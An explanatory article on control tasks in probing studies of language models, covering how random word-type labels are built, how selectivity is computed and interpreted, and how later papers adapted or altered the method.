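# Control tasks with random word-type labels and the selectivity of probes

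## Probes and the problem of memorized words

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal vectors of a neural network. Researchers commonly use probes to study what language models have learned about language. Probes often score very high, but a high score is hard to interpret. The network's vectors may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them from its own labeled training examples. To help distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary one fixed random label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

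To probe a trained model, a researcher runs sentences through it and records the vector, or representation, that it computes for each word at a chosen layer. The model's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained on a dataset that pairs each word with its correct label. The score is the probe's accuracy on sentences that were not used to train it. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the model as f, the representation of an input x at layer l as f_l(x), and the probe as a function g from f_l(x) to a predicted label. The measured performance depends on f, the data used to train f, g, and the labeled data used to train g.

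Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. By 2016 other groups were probing translation systems, sentence vectors and image networks. The method is still used on current language models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), for example, trains probes to recover a word's base form and its inflection at every layer. Researchers have taken good accuracy as a sign that a representation is high-quality, or that the information in it is "readable" or "extractable", though Belinkov observes that they often don't define these words. They have taken poor accuracy as a sign that the information is missing.

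Hewitt's blog post on the 2019 work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, explains that the idea of a model having developed a notion of nouns and verbs is too loose to test directly. A probing experiment can instead test whether the representation has features that predict the property, whether a particular family of functions can use them after training in a particular way on a particular dataset, and whether the predictions hold on new examples and are better than those from a baseline representation.

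### Words, tags and trees

A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens but four types, since "the" occurs twice. Modern models compute a representation for each token, so the two occurrences of "the" get different vectors.

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each token a grammatical class such as noun, verb or adjective. In *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report that 86% of the word types in a *Wall Street Journal* corpus have only one possible tag. The ambiguous words are common, though, and make up 55% of the tokens. "Back" alone can carry six different tags, including noun ("in the back"), verb ("back the bill") and adverb ("I was twenty-one back then"). A program that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag is still right about 92%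 of the time, about five points below the best taggers and human annotators, who reach about 97%.

The usual source of labels is the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes how a program first tagged the text and human annotators then corrected the tags and marked the grammatical structure of more than half of the text. The tags often depend on a word's role in the sentence. "Both" gets a different tag in each of "both the boys", "the boys both", "both of the boys" and "both boys and girls", so a tagger that uses only the word itself cannot get all four right. Hewitt and Liang use a set of 45 tags and train their probes on 39,832 sentences.

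Their other task, dependency edge prediction, is to give the position of each word's parent in a dependency tree, which represents the structure of the sentence. Every word except the root has another word as its parent. In "Janet will back the bill", the root is "back", which is the parent of "Janet", "will" and "bill", and "bill" is the parent of "the". The correct answer is therefore 3 for "Janet" and 5 for "the". Hewitt and Liang leave the root out of the scoring and score every other prediction separately, so a probe's answers need not form a valid tree.

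### The model and the probes

The 2019 study uses representations from ELMo, a language model presented in *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018). ELMo combines a network that reads a sentence from left to right and predicts the next word with one that reads from right to left and predicts the previous word. Its bottom layer computes a word's vector from its spelling alone, so "play" has the same vector there in every sentence. The two layers above it are LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a running state from word to word, so their vectors also depend on the rest of the sentence. At each of these two layers, each direction contributes 512 numbers per token, for a total of 1,024. Hewitt and Liang call the output of the lower LSTM layer ELMo1 and the output of the upper one ELMo2, and they run most of their experiments on ELMo1.

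The simplest probe they use is linear. For a token with representation hᵢ it computes

softmax(Ahᵢ + b),

where A is a matrix with one row per tag and b is a vector of constants. Each row of A gives its tag a score by a weighted sum of the numbers in hᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, puts one or more hidden layers between the representation and the scores. With the constants left out, the version with one hidden layer, MLP-1, is

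softmax(W₂ g(W₁hᵢ)),

where g is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. MLP-2 repeats the hidden step: softmax(W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁hᵢ))). The ReLU lets these probes respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can pick out. They are also much larger. On ELMo's vectors and 45 tags, the full linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while an MLP-1 with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million.

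Finding a parent means comparing two words, so the counterpart of the linear probe is a bilinear one. It gives each candidate parent j of token i the score

hⱼᵀAhᵢ + b,

and a softmax over all positions in the sentence turns these scores into probabilities. Here the matrix A sits between the two vectors and weighs every product of a number in one with a number in the other. The MLP probes for this task join the two vectors end to end and compute one score for each pair.

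### How a probe can succeed by recognizing words

Peters and colleagues, who introduced ELMo, trained a linear classifier to tag parts of speech from its representations. On the Penn Treebank, the classifier reached 97.3% accuracy from the lower contextual layer and 96.8% from the upper one, close to specialized taggers. Because a linear classifier adds so little capacity, they called this a direct test of the representations. The test is direct only if the classifier cannot do much of the tagging by itself.

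A probe may be able to predict parts of speech by memorizing words, if each vector still reveals which word it came from. If the probe can recognize "llama" and the training labels always mark it as a noun, the probe can learn to label every later "llama" a noun. It can do the same for "mango" and thousands of other words, even if the vectors for "llama" and "mango" share nothing that distinguishes them from verbs. Testing on held-out text is a weak safeguard against this, because most words in the new sentences also appear in the training data.

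Probes can identify words from their vectors in recent models, though not equally well at every layer. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the input token from its vector in models that include Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the output. Word identity therefore remains a concern in part-of-speech probing, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) checks for it as a possible confound.

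Hewitt and Liang argue more generally that if a representation keeps all the information in the sentence, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. In his post, Hewitt compares this to a camera, which hasn't learned to classify images just because a neural network can learn to label its photographs.

The post illustrates the danger with a toy language whose words fall into three classes, Q, R and S. A model represents each token by one of two symbols, M or N. The symbols partly match the classes, but nothing in them separates R from S. To see the effect in numbers, suppose that the language has four words and that a test text of 100 tokens looks like this:

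| Word | Tokens | Correct class | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30 | Q | M |
| b | 20 | R | N |
| c | 30 | S | N |
| d | 10 | Q | M |
| d | 10 | R | N |

A probe given only the symbols does best by predicting Q for M and either R or S for N. It gets 70 tokens right, and its errors show that the representation does not distinguish R from S. Real vectors hold more than one symbol, however, and probably include word identity. A probe that is also given the word can learn from its training labels that b is R and c is S, and can use the symbol to settle the ambiguous word d. It gets all 100 tokens right, so its score no longer shows that the representation lacks the distinction between R and S, which the probe learned from the labels.

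Comparing the result with a most-frequent-tag baseline would not reveal the gap. In this example, knowing the words alone gives 90 correct answers, so the probe beats the baseline by ten points. Those ten points reflect a real feature of the representation, the difference between M and N, but they are not evidence about R and S. The post calls this situation, in which a probe combines unrelated signals and memorizes arbitrary distinctions from them, the "probe confounder problem".

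### Untrained encoders and random labels

A year before control tasks were introduced, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found signs of such memorization in real tagging experiments, reported in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained LSTM encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector per word, on language modeling, translation and two other objectives, and kept some encoders at their random starting weights for comparison. They then trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict Penn Treebank tags from the vectors.

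The untrained networks did surprisingly well. Even their bottom layer, where each word has nothing but an arbitrary random vector, allowed about 90% accuracy, which matches the most-frequent-tag baseline. Those vectors contain no grammar at all, so the probe must have learned every one of the tags from its own labels. One layer up, where the random LSTM mixes in traces of the neighboring words, accuracy rose to 93.8%, about three points short of the best trained encoder. The picture changed when Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data:

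| Probe's training data | Most frequent tag | Untrained encoder, first LSTM layer | Best trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

With 1% of the data, the probe on untrained vectors falls below the baseline, while the probe on trained vectors loses little more than two points. Zhang and Bowman suggested that a probe with plenty of data memorizes configurations of neighboring words and their tags, and that a small sample contains too few of these configurations. To test this, they trained classifiers to name a nearby word from a single vector. The untrained encoders did this better than every trained one. Trained encoders' advantage in tagging therefore cannot come from better access to neighboring words, and Zhang and Bowman concluded that those encoders do represent syntax.

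This is good evidence about the encoders, but it does not show how much a given probe could memorize from the trained vectors themselves. All the tagging results also come from one probe design, so they cannot show whether a smaller probe would have memorized less.

Researchers in image recognition already had a way to measure memorization directly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of training images with random ones and trained standard networks on the relabeled images. On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, an Inception network fitted the random labels with 100% training accuracy. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 categories, training accuracy still reached 95.20%. Accuracy on new images stayed at chance because each image's label was assigned independently, so the training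 labels held no information about the labels of other images.

Labels drawn this way would reveal little about the memorization that matters in probing, which carries over to new text because words recur. Hewitt and Liang therefore assigned the random labels to word types. If "llama" draws the label "adverb", every "llama" in the training and held-out text is labeled an adverb, so a probe can score well on new sentences by memorizing each word's label during training. Zhang and Bowman had tested probes on the original task using an untrained representation. A control task instead uses the trained representation with a task that the model cannot have learned.

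## How a control task is built and what solving it requires

Hewitt and Liang define a control task by two properties, structure and randomness. Structure means that the correct output for a token depends only on its word type, so a probe can succeed by memorizing the output for each type. Randomness means that each type's output is drawn independently, so knowing the label of "llama" doesn't help predict the label of "alpaca", even if the model's vectors for the two words are close together.

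### Random tags for word types

A control task always accompanies one real task. For part-of-speech tagging, a researcher builds it as follows:

1. List every word type in the dataset, including types that occur only in the held-out text.
2. For each type v, draw a control behavior C(v) at random. Here C(v) is simply one of the 45 tags.
3. Label every token with the behavior of its type, ignoring the context. A sentence x₁, …, x_T gets the labels C(x₁), …, C(x_T).
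4. Keep everything else from the real task: the sentences, the vectors, the division into training and held-out text, and the set of 45 possible outputs.

The researcher then trains a fresh probe of the same kind on the new labels. A control task is easy to add to an existing dataset because it requires no manual annotation. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, did so for MasakhaPOS, a collection of tagged text in African languages.

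Take the sentences "She saw the dog" and "The dog broke the saw", and treat "The" and "the" as one type. There are five types. Suppose that "she" draws noun, "saw" draws adjective, "the" draws verb, "dog" draws noun and "broke" draws preposition. The labels are then:

| | She | saw | the | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control label | noun | adjective | verb | noun |

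| | The | dog | broke | the | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control label | verb | noun | preposition | verb | adjective |

The random label for "dog" happens to match its real tag, and "she" has the same label. Independent draws will produce some coincidences like these, and they do no harm. The more important difference from the real tags is that "saw" has the same control label in both sentences, although it is a verb in one and a noun in the other.

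In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to this loss of ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it can have only one label. They argue that the result may be a fairly trivial task that does not look like natural language. The control task is easier than real tagging because a probe never needs the context, but it is also harder in one way because words that behave alike no longer have the same label.

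### Choosing how to draw the labels

Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word type one of the 45 tags, with each tag's probability equal to its share of the tokens in the real task. If 14% of the tokens are singular nouns, each word type has a 14% chance of getting that label, and on average 14% of the tokens in the control task will have it.

They add that the exact distribution isn't crucial, but matching the frequencies makes the two accuracies easier to compare. With matched frequencies, a probe that always answers "singular noun" would score about 14% on average on both tasks. If all 45 tags were equally likely in the control task, the probe would still score 14% on the real task but would average only about 2% on the control task, a 12-point gap caused by the label frequencies alone. Some studies use a simpler draw. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace,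 Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) randomly gives each word one of 17 arbitrary labels, the number of tags in its real task.

Even a frequency-matched draw matches only on average, because a few words make up so much of any text. If "the" accounts for 5% of the tokens and draws a tag that occurs once in a thousand tokens of the real task, that tag becomes at least 50 times as common in the control task. The size of the effect follows from the variance of a label's share. If a type v makes up a fraction q(v) of the tokens, a label with probability p covers a share of the tokens whose variance is

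p(1 − p) Σ q(v)²,

where the sum runs over all types. With 10,000 equally common types and p = 0.14, the standard deviation is about 0.35 percentage points, so the share would almost always be close to 14%. Now suppose instead that five words make up 4% of the tokens each and that all other words are rare. The standard deviation rises to about 3.1 points, and shares of 11% or 17% would be unremarkable.

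One remedy is to repeat the draw several times and average the control accuracies. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, ran their real and control tasks with three random seeds each and averaged the scores. Researchers comparing the layers of a model can also use the same control labels for every layer, as Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021) did in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*. An unusual draw would then affect every layer's labels.

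### Random parents in a sentence

Dependency edge prediction needs a different kind of control behavior. Its outputs are positions in the sentence, from 1 to the sentence length T, so the set of possible outputs changes from sentence to sentence. If "dog" simply drew position 9, its label would make no sense in a sentence of five words. Hewitt and Liang therefore use three rules that work at any length:

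- **Attach to self:** the parent of the token at position i is i.
- **Attach to first:** the parent is 1.
- **Attach to last:** the parent is T.

Each word type draws one of these rules with equal probability. Suppose that "she" and "dog" draw "attach to first", "saw" draws "attach to last", and "the" and "broke" draw "attach to self". The two example sentences then get these parents:

| | She (1) | saw (2) | the (3) | dog (4) |
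|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real parent | 2 | root | 4 | 2 |
| Control parent | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

| | The (1) | dog (2) | broke (3) | the (4) | saw (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real parent | 2 | 3 | root | 5 | 3 |
| Control parent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The control parent of "saw" is 4 in one sentence and 5 in the other, even though its rule is the same. These answers do not form a tree because some words are their own parents, but the real task does not require a tree either.

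This version requires a little more of a probe than recognizing words. The bilinear and MLP probes score one pair of vectors at a time and receive no position numbers. To follow "attach to last", a probe must recognize the type of the token it is labeling and also detect from the other vector that the other token ends the sentence. Final punctuation probably helps, since the Penn Treebank counts a full stop as a token.

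### Recognizing a word and recalling its label

To solve the part-of-speech control task, a probe must identify the word type from the vector hᵢ and output the label assigned to that type. A linear probe does both in one step with a single matrix, whose row for "adjective" must give high scores to the vectors of all the words that were randomly assigned that label and lower scores to the vectors of other words.

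Real tags are much easier to learn than control labels if the representation already reflects grammar. When the vectors of most nouns share a feature, a probe can use it to tag thousands of nouns, including ones it never saw in training. No such feature is available for the control labels. Learning that "llama" is labeled an adverb does not help the probe label "mango", so it has to learn the label of each word type separately, which means 10,000 labels for a vocabulary of 10,000 types. A small probe may therefore do well on the real task and badly on the control task.

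Pimentel and colleagues argue that, in principle, a probe can always recover the word type. There are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two tokens in different contexts are extremely unlikely to get the same vector. If no two do, some function maps every vector to its word type. But the argument ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and a probe may not be able to learn the function, which Pimentel and colleagues note might be arbitrarily hard to estimate from data. Low control accuracy can therefore occur because the probe cannot store many labels or because the representation makes the words hard to tell apart.

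### The highest possible score

Even perfect memorization does not give 100% accuracy on the control task, because some words in the held-out text never occur in the training text. Let u be the share of held-out tokens whose types are new, and let c be the accuracy of the best guess on those tokens. The ceiling is then

(1 − u) + uc.

The first term covers the familiar types. A memorized label is always right for them because control labels have no ambiguity or annotation errors. The second term covers the new types. Their labels are drawn independently, so they can't be inferred from the training labels, and the best strategy is to always guess the most probable label. The ceiling is approximate because that label may, by chance, occur more or less often among the new words than expected.

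Pimentel and colleagues point out that a simple lookup table reaches this ceiling without any learned parameters. If a word occurred in the training set, the table returns the label it had there. Otherwise it returns the most common label in the training set. Its accuracy is

1 − u(1 − c),

which is the same formula rearranged, with c now the share of the most common label. Suppose that a test set has 10,000 tokens, that 3% of them belong to new types, and that the most common label covers 14% of tokens. The table labels all 9,700 familiar tokens correctly. Of the 300 new tokens it gets about 42 right and 258 wrong. Its accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.86 = 0.9742, or about 97.4%.

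The other choices described above hardly change this figure. If all 45 tags were equally likely, c would be 1/45 and the ceiling about 97.1%. In the dependency version, a guess among the three rules is right at least a third of the time, so the ceiling is about 98%.

Guessing each word's most frequent tag gets only about 92% of the real tags right, so memorization alone works better on the control task than on the real one. Pimentel and colleagues present this as a flaw in the design, and they also question whether memorization should count against a probe at all. Hewitt and Liang, however, need a task that only memorization can solve because they use it to measure a probe's ability to memorize.

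The lookup table also has the advantage of using the word itself, while a probe has only a vector. Actual probes can fall far short of the ceiling. The MLP probe of Starace and colleagues averaged 96% on real tags but only 63% on the control labels. They stopped training on the control task after the same number of steps as on the real one, to keep the conditions equal. But memorizing thousands of unrelated labels may well take longer than learning a general pattern, so the probe might have scored higher with more training.

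Control accuracy is an average over tokens, so it depends mostly on common words, and a probe can score in this range without memorizing most of the vocabulary. Suppose the 100 most common types make up half of the tokens. A probe that learned only the labels of those types, and guessed the most common label everywhere else, would score about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 57%.

### Splits with no shared words

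Researchers can stop memorized words from helping by dividing the data by word type, so that no word in the test set occurs in the training set. In the formula for the ceiling, u is then 1 and the ceiling falls to c. In the example above, the lookup table's accuracy would drop from 97.4% to 14%.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) used such a split to study how language models count letters. Models including Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 did little better than chance when asked how many times a letter occurs in a word. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter at each layer to find out whether the models represented the count internally. Memorization would be a serious problem here because, as in a control task, each word always has the same label. "Apple" always contains two p's, so a lookup table would be right about every word it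 had seen.

Datta and colleagues therefore split the word types into training (70%), development (15%) and test (15%) sets, with no word in more than one set. At most layers, the probes still classified more than 80% of the new words correctly. Chance was at most 50%, because the dataset had equal numbers of words for each count. The probes must have used something in the vectors that carries over from one word to another. Datta and colleagues left out control tasks, reasoning that their split already prevented memorization. A control task would have added little anyway, because no probe could be expected to beat chance on random labels for words it had not seen in training.

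The split still allows some shortcuts, because language models usually break longer words into pieces, and two different words can end in the same piece. A probe could learn that words ending in "tion" tend to contain an "i" without representing the whole word's spelling. Datta and colleagues ruled this out in a separate experiment on individual pieces, in which no piece occurred in more than one set. Accuracy was above 90% in the early layers of Qwen 2.5.

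Putting different word types in the training and test sets causes more problems for part-of-speech tagging. English has only a few determiners, and "the" accounts for a large share of their occurrences. If "the" is in the training set, it can't appear in the test set, so the test text doesn't resemble ordinary English.

A milder option is to keep the usual split and score familiar and new words separately. Shapiro and colleagues did this with probes for grammatical features in multilingual BERT, a language model trained on text in 104 languages. They compared probes trained on one language with probes trained on six languages together. In Croatian, Finnish, Hebrew and Turkish, the gap between scores on familiar and new words tended to be smaller for the six-language probes, which suggests that they memorized less. Some of the Hebrew and Turkish probes even did better on new words. But in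 Spanish, the gap was generally larger for the six-language probes. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the larger amount of Spanish training text encouraged memorization.

### Words in several pieces

ELMo computes one vector per word, so Hewitt and Liang could pair each vector with a label. Most newer models produce one vector for each piece of a word, so researchers have to choose how to represent the whole word. Aduah and Meyer use the first piece's vector, Datta and colleagues usually use the last piece's, and Pimentel and colleagues average the vectors of all the pieces. Starace and colleagues tried the first piece's vector, the average, and the largest value in each dimension, and chose a method for each combination of model, language and task.

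The choice of how to combine the vectors can affect the control task more than the real one. Shapiro and colleagues found that summing them gave about the same real-task scores as averaging them, but higher selectivity.

Using the first piece causes a problem in models that read only from left to right, because the model computes that piece's vector before it reaches the rest of the word. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* uses the first piece with Llama 3 8B, which is such a model, and gives each word type a random tag as a control. If "unfair" and "unhappy" both begin with the piece "un", the vectors for that piece can distinguish the two words only through clues in the earlier context. No probe, however large, could reliably memorize different labels for them. Control accuracy would then be low because of the choice of vector, not because of any limit on the probe.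 Using the last piece avoids this problem, which also matters less in models that read in both directions, such as those that Aduah and Meyer probe.

### Other kinds of labels

Some tasks assign several labels to one word. For example, a noun can be feminine, plural and accusative at once. Shapiro and colleagues trained linear probes to predict between 35 and 89 such features together. The correct answer for each word is a list with a one for every feature that applies and a zero for every other feature. To build the control task, they drew a random list for each word type, setting each entry to one with a probability equal to the feature's frequency in the training data. A feature found on 4 of 100 tokens therefore had a 4% chance of applying to any given type. They set a minimum probability of 0.1% so that rare features would also appear in the control task.

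If each feature is drawn separately, a word can be labeled both singular and plural, or neither. These combinations don't affect a linear probe, because it computes a separate score for each feature. They could affect a probe with a hidden layer, which can use correlations between real features that are missing from the control task.

Labels can also be numbers, and they can apply to sequences of words. Wang and colleagues trained probes to predict statistics such as the log-probability of a token given the one before it. For that statistic, a "type" is a pair of neighboring tokens, and the control task assigns each pair a random number drawn from the distribution of the statistic's real values. For statistics about three tokens, the type is a triple.

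In these tasks, unlike in their part-of-speech task, Wang and colleagues kept the types in the training and test sets separate. Memorizing pairs or triples therefore does not help the control probe on the test set, and its score no longer measures how much it can memorize. The scores are R² values, which are 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. A control probe that has fitted random numbers can easily score below zero. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the control score, so a negative control score raises it. For some of these tasks, selectivity came out above 1, the maximum possible R².

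A control task for pairs can also miss memorization of single tokens. Every token in the test pairs also occurs in the training set, so a probe could memorize how common each token is, which helps predict its probability after another token. Wang and colleagues test for this differently, by subtracting the token's overall log-probability from the target and training a probe on the remainder, which measures how strongly the two tokens are associated. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, the best R² fell from 0.824 to 0.625. Token frequency therefore seems to account for part of the higher score, but a linear probe can still extract a good deal of information about the pair.

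A control task can also assign random labels to positions instead of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines internal vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict whether inserting a vector into another run of the model will recover the answer. Vectors from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One control task therefore gives each position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the vectors at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between each vector and its result. A probe that scores higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must distinguish successful from unsuccessful vectors at the same position.

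Some tasks have no obvious unit to assign a random label to. Aduah and Meyer could not use word-level control behaviors for classifying whole news articles by topic. They also saw no clear way to extend the method to names of people, places and organizations, since a name can span several words. For both tasks, they used representations from untrained networks as the baseline. Wang and colleagues built a control task for names by treating it as a word-level task. The probe had to classify each word within a name as part of the name of a person, organization or place, and they left out all other words.

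## How selectivity is computed and read

Computing selectivity takes two probes, one for the real labels and one for the control labels. If the held-out text has N tokens, and the real-task probe gets R of them right while the control probe gets K right, selectivity is (R − K)/N. The steps are:

1. Choose a layer, a kind of probe and its settings, such as the number of hidden units and the rule for ending training.
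2. Train a probe on the real labels and score it on the held-out text.
3. Start again from new random weights and train a second probe, of the same kind and with the same settings, on the control labels.
4. Score the second probe on the control labels of the same held-out text.
5. Subtract the control accuracy from the real-task accuracy.

The control probe uses nothing learned by the probe for the linguistic task, so selectivity describes a kind of probe, with particular settings, on a particular representation. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their skill and their materials.

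Even when both probes have the same settings, researchers must choose when to stop training. Starace and colleagues trained both probes for the same number of steps, but Hewitt and Liang gave both the same stopping rule. They halved the learning rate after each pass through the training data that didn't bring the loss on the development text to a new low, and stopped after four such passes in a row. This rule lets a control probe train for longer if memorizing takes longer.

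*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tunes the probe's penalty on large weights using the real task, then reuses it for the control probe. The control score therefore measures how much the probe could have memorized with the settings that produced the real score. Tuning the penalty separately for the control task would instead measure the most that kind of probe can memorize, and would tend to lower selectivity.

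For a worked example, suppose that a researcher tests a small probe and a large one on the same layer, with 10,000 held-out tokens:

| Probe | Real tags right | Control labels right | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9,500 | 6,500 | 95% − 65% = 30 points |
| Large | 9,600 | 9,300 | 96% − 93% = 3 points |

The large probe gets 100 more tokens right than the small probe on the real task and 2,800 more on the control task. From selectivity alone, we cannot tell whether its extra point of real accuracy comes from features that the small probe cannot use or from its greater ability to memorize.

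### High, low and negative values

High selectivity means that a probe learned the real labels well and arbitrary labels much less well. It probably relied on features that many words share. If accuracy is high but selectivity is low, the probe could have learned much of the task by itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the representation.

Control accuracy shows how much a probe can memorize, but the probe may memorize less on the real task. The small probe's 65% does not mean that memorization produced 65 of its 95 points, because on the real task it can also use grammatical features and may have little need to memorize. Similarly, the large probe's 93% shows only that it could have memorized most words. Its real accuracy is still evidence about the vectors, because the probe must have used some information about the context to beat the most-frequent-tag baseline of about 92%.

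Low selectivity can also result from uneven label frequencies. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained MLP probes to predict answers from the internal vectors of language models. In six cases, a probe for an object's color ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 82% of the time. Nadaf rejected all six results because they failed a selectivity test based on control tasks, and attributed the high scores to the label frequencies. A list of ten common colors will usually include the right one, whatever the vector contains, and will do about as well on random labels drawn from the same colors.

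Negative selectivity means that the probe scored higher on the control task than on the real one. This can happen because the control labels, unlike the real ones, have no ambiguity or annotation errors. Hewitt and Liang found a selectivity of −0.7 points for one MLP probe on dependency edges. This means that a probe could score equally high on a task with the same inputs and outputs by memorizing. It does not mean that the vectors lack information about syntax, since the probe still identified more than 92% of the real parents.

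Values this close to zero may also be due to chance. With 10,000 held-out tokens and two accuracies around 93%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points if the errors are independent. Drawing the control labels at random adds variation.

### The same selectivity from different accuracies

Selectivity is a single number, so very different results can share the same value:

| Probe | Real-task accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
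|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 77% | 20 points |
| B | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| C | 45% | 25% | 20 points |

Probe A predicts the property almost perfectly but can also memorize most of the control labels. Probe C memorizes few of them and gets more than half of the real labels wrong. A researcher would draw opposite conclusions from A and C about whether the representation supports accurate tagging, so a paper needs to report accuracy on both the real and the control labels.

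A ratio of errors is an alternative to the difference. Writing error for 1 − accuracy, the error-reduction ratio is

1 − (real-task error / control error).

It is 1 if the probe makes no errors on the real task, 0 if the two errors are equal, and negative if the real-task error is larger. For the three probes in the table, it is 0.87, 0.40 and 0.27. Probe A does best because its real-task error of 3% is small compared with its control error of 23%. The formula can also be written as

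selectivity / (1 − control accuracy),

which is selectivity as a share of the highest value possible with that control accuracy.

In the earlier example, the small probe's ratio is 1 − 5/35 = 0.86 and the large probe's is 1 − 4/7 = 0.43. The small probe still scores higher, but by a factor of two instead of ten. The gap is smaller because the large probe's high control accuracy left little room for a higher real score.

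The ratio becomes unstable when the control error is small. If the real-task error is 3%, reducing the control error from 4% to 2.6% changes the ratio from 0.25 to −0.15, while selectivity falls by only 1.4 points. Different results can also have the same ratio. A probe with 90% real accuracy and 23% control accuracy has the same ratio as probe A, 0.87, so researchers still need to report both accuracies.

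### Comparing selectivity across tasks

The highest possible selectivity depends on how many labels there are and how common each one is. In a task with two equally common labels, a probe that memorizes nothing still gets about 50% of the control labels right by guessing, so selectivity can hardly exceed 50 points. With 45 tags, the most common of which covers 14% of tokens, selectivity can reach about 86 points. A selectivity of 40 is close to the maximum in the first task but less than half of it in the second. The error-reduction ratio corrects for some of this difference because it divides selectivity by the gap between control accuracy and 100%.

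Selectivity also depends on how many held-out words are new, meaning absent from the training set. With 3% new words, as in the lookup-table example, the ceiling on control accuracy is about 97.4%. With 30%, as might happen with a small training set or a language with many word forms, it falls to 1 − 0.30 × 0.86 = 74.2%. A perfect memorizer with 95% accuracy on the real task would then have a selectivity of 20.8 points instead of −2.4, even though its ability to memorize has not changed. In practice, real accuracy would also fall on text with many new words, but usually by less than control accuracy, because a probe can apply grammatical features to words it has never seen.

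These differences matter much less when a researcher compares probes or layers on the same dataset with the same control labels, because the ceiling and the chance level stay fixed. To compare selectivity across datasets, a reader also needs to know the number of labels, their frequencies and the share of new words.

The meaning of a selectivity value also depends on the score used, because a difference of 0.2 between two R² values is not equivalent to a difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy.

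### Random labels for each example

Some papers that cite control tasks change a crucial part of the design by drawing a separate random label for each example. As with the randomly labeled images that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used, the training labels then hold no information about the labels of new examples. Suppose that there are m equally likely labels and that a probe predicts label k for a share q(k) of the held-out examples. Its expected accuracy is

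Σ q(k) × 1/m = 1/m,

because the shares add up to 1. This holds for every probe, however large, and for every representation. Apart from random variation, selectivity is then just accuracy minus chance, and subtracting the same constant from every score cannot change how the probes rank.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026) studies networks that forecast series such as electricity use or weather measurements. In PatchTST, the main model, each token represents 16 consecutive measurements. Linear probes predict properties of these measurements, such as which quartile their variance falls in. Kim and Kim report selectivity and cite the 2019 paper, but they draw one of four random labels independently for each token. They explain that this control gives the chance level and does not measure the probe's capacity. They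 limit capacity by keeping the probes linear, like the part of the model that produces the forecast.

Subtracting control accuracy changed little in Kim and Kim's results. In PatchTST, average control accuracy was between 25.30% and 25.33% at every layer, with chance at 25%. The small excess may exist because they tested each probe every 500 training steps and reported its best score. For their three main properties, average selectivity rose by 26.70 points between the model's input vectors and the output of its first layer, while accuracy alone rose by 26.71 points.

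An MLP probe from the same study shows why it is a problem to leave capacity unmeasured. On one dataset, it identified the variance quartile from the input vectors with 99.0% accuracy, compared with 38.9% for a linear probe. Kim and Kim conclude that the MLP can recover the original measurements and calculate the variance itself. On labels drawn separately for each token, however, both probes would score about 25%. The MLP's selectivity would be about 74 points and the linear probe's about 14, so the MLP would look much more selective even though it does more of the computation itself.

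The random labels in this study are also equally common, while some of the real ones are not. One task is to identify the strongest of four frequency bands. The same band is strongest so often that a probe on the input vectors does no better than always choosing it, yet the probe's selectivity is 68.3 points. The average selectivity for the three main properties at the same stage is 12.2 points. Kim and Kim call the frequency task degenerate and leave it out of their main analysis.

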